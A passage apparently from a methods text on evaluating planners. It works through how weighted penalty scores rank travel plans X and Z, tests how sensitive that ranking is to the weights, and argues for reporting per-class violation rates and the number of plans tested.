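Z scores 9 − 5.6 = 3.4 and loses to X because the deductions add up, although Z is well within all three acceptable rates. It uses half of its allowance for hotels, two fifths for restaurants and half for budgets. These fractions sum to 1.4, and any total above 1 loses. This may be what the designer wants, since a traveller can suffer from several faults at once. A designer who meant the three rates as separate limits should use three pass marks instead of weights.

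The third step is to vary the weights. Halving any one weight leaves X ahead, with Z scoring between 4.2 and 4.4. Halving any two puts Z ahead, with a score between 5.2 and 5.4. The ranking therefore holds under a moderate disagreement about one class but not about two. Trying half, the same and double for each of three weights takes 27 calculations. For a score that multiplies or uses a gate, the evaluator also has to vary how violations are spread across plans, as the CARLA example with the busy second half shows.

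Finally, a paper should report the violation rate for each class and the number of plans tested. Z's rate of 0.5 per cent for missing hotels could be one plan in 200 or ten in 2,000, and one in 200 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Even with no missing hotels, it takes about 300 test plans to show that. Given the mean preference score and the three rates, a reader who thinks the penalty for a missing hotel should be 1,000 points can work out that Z would score 0.4.
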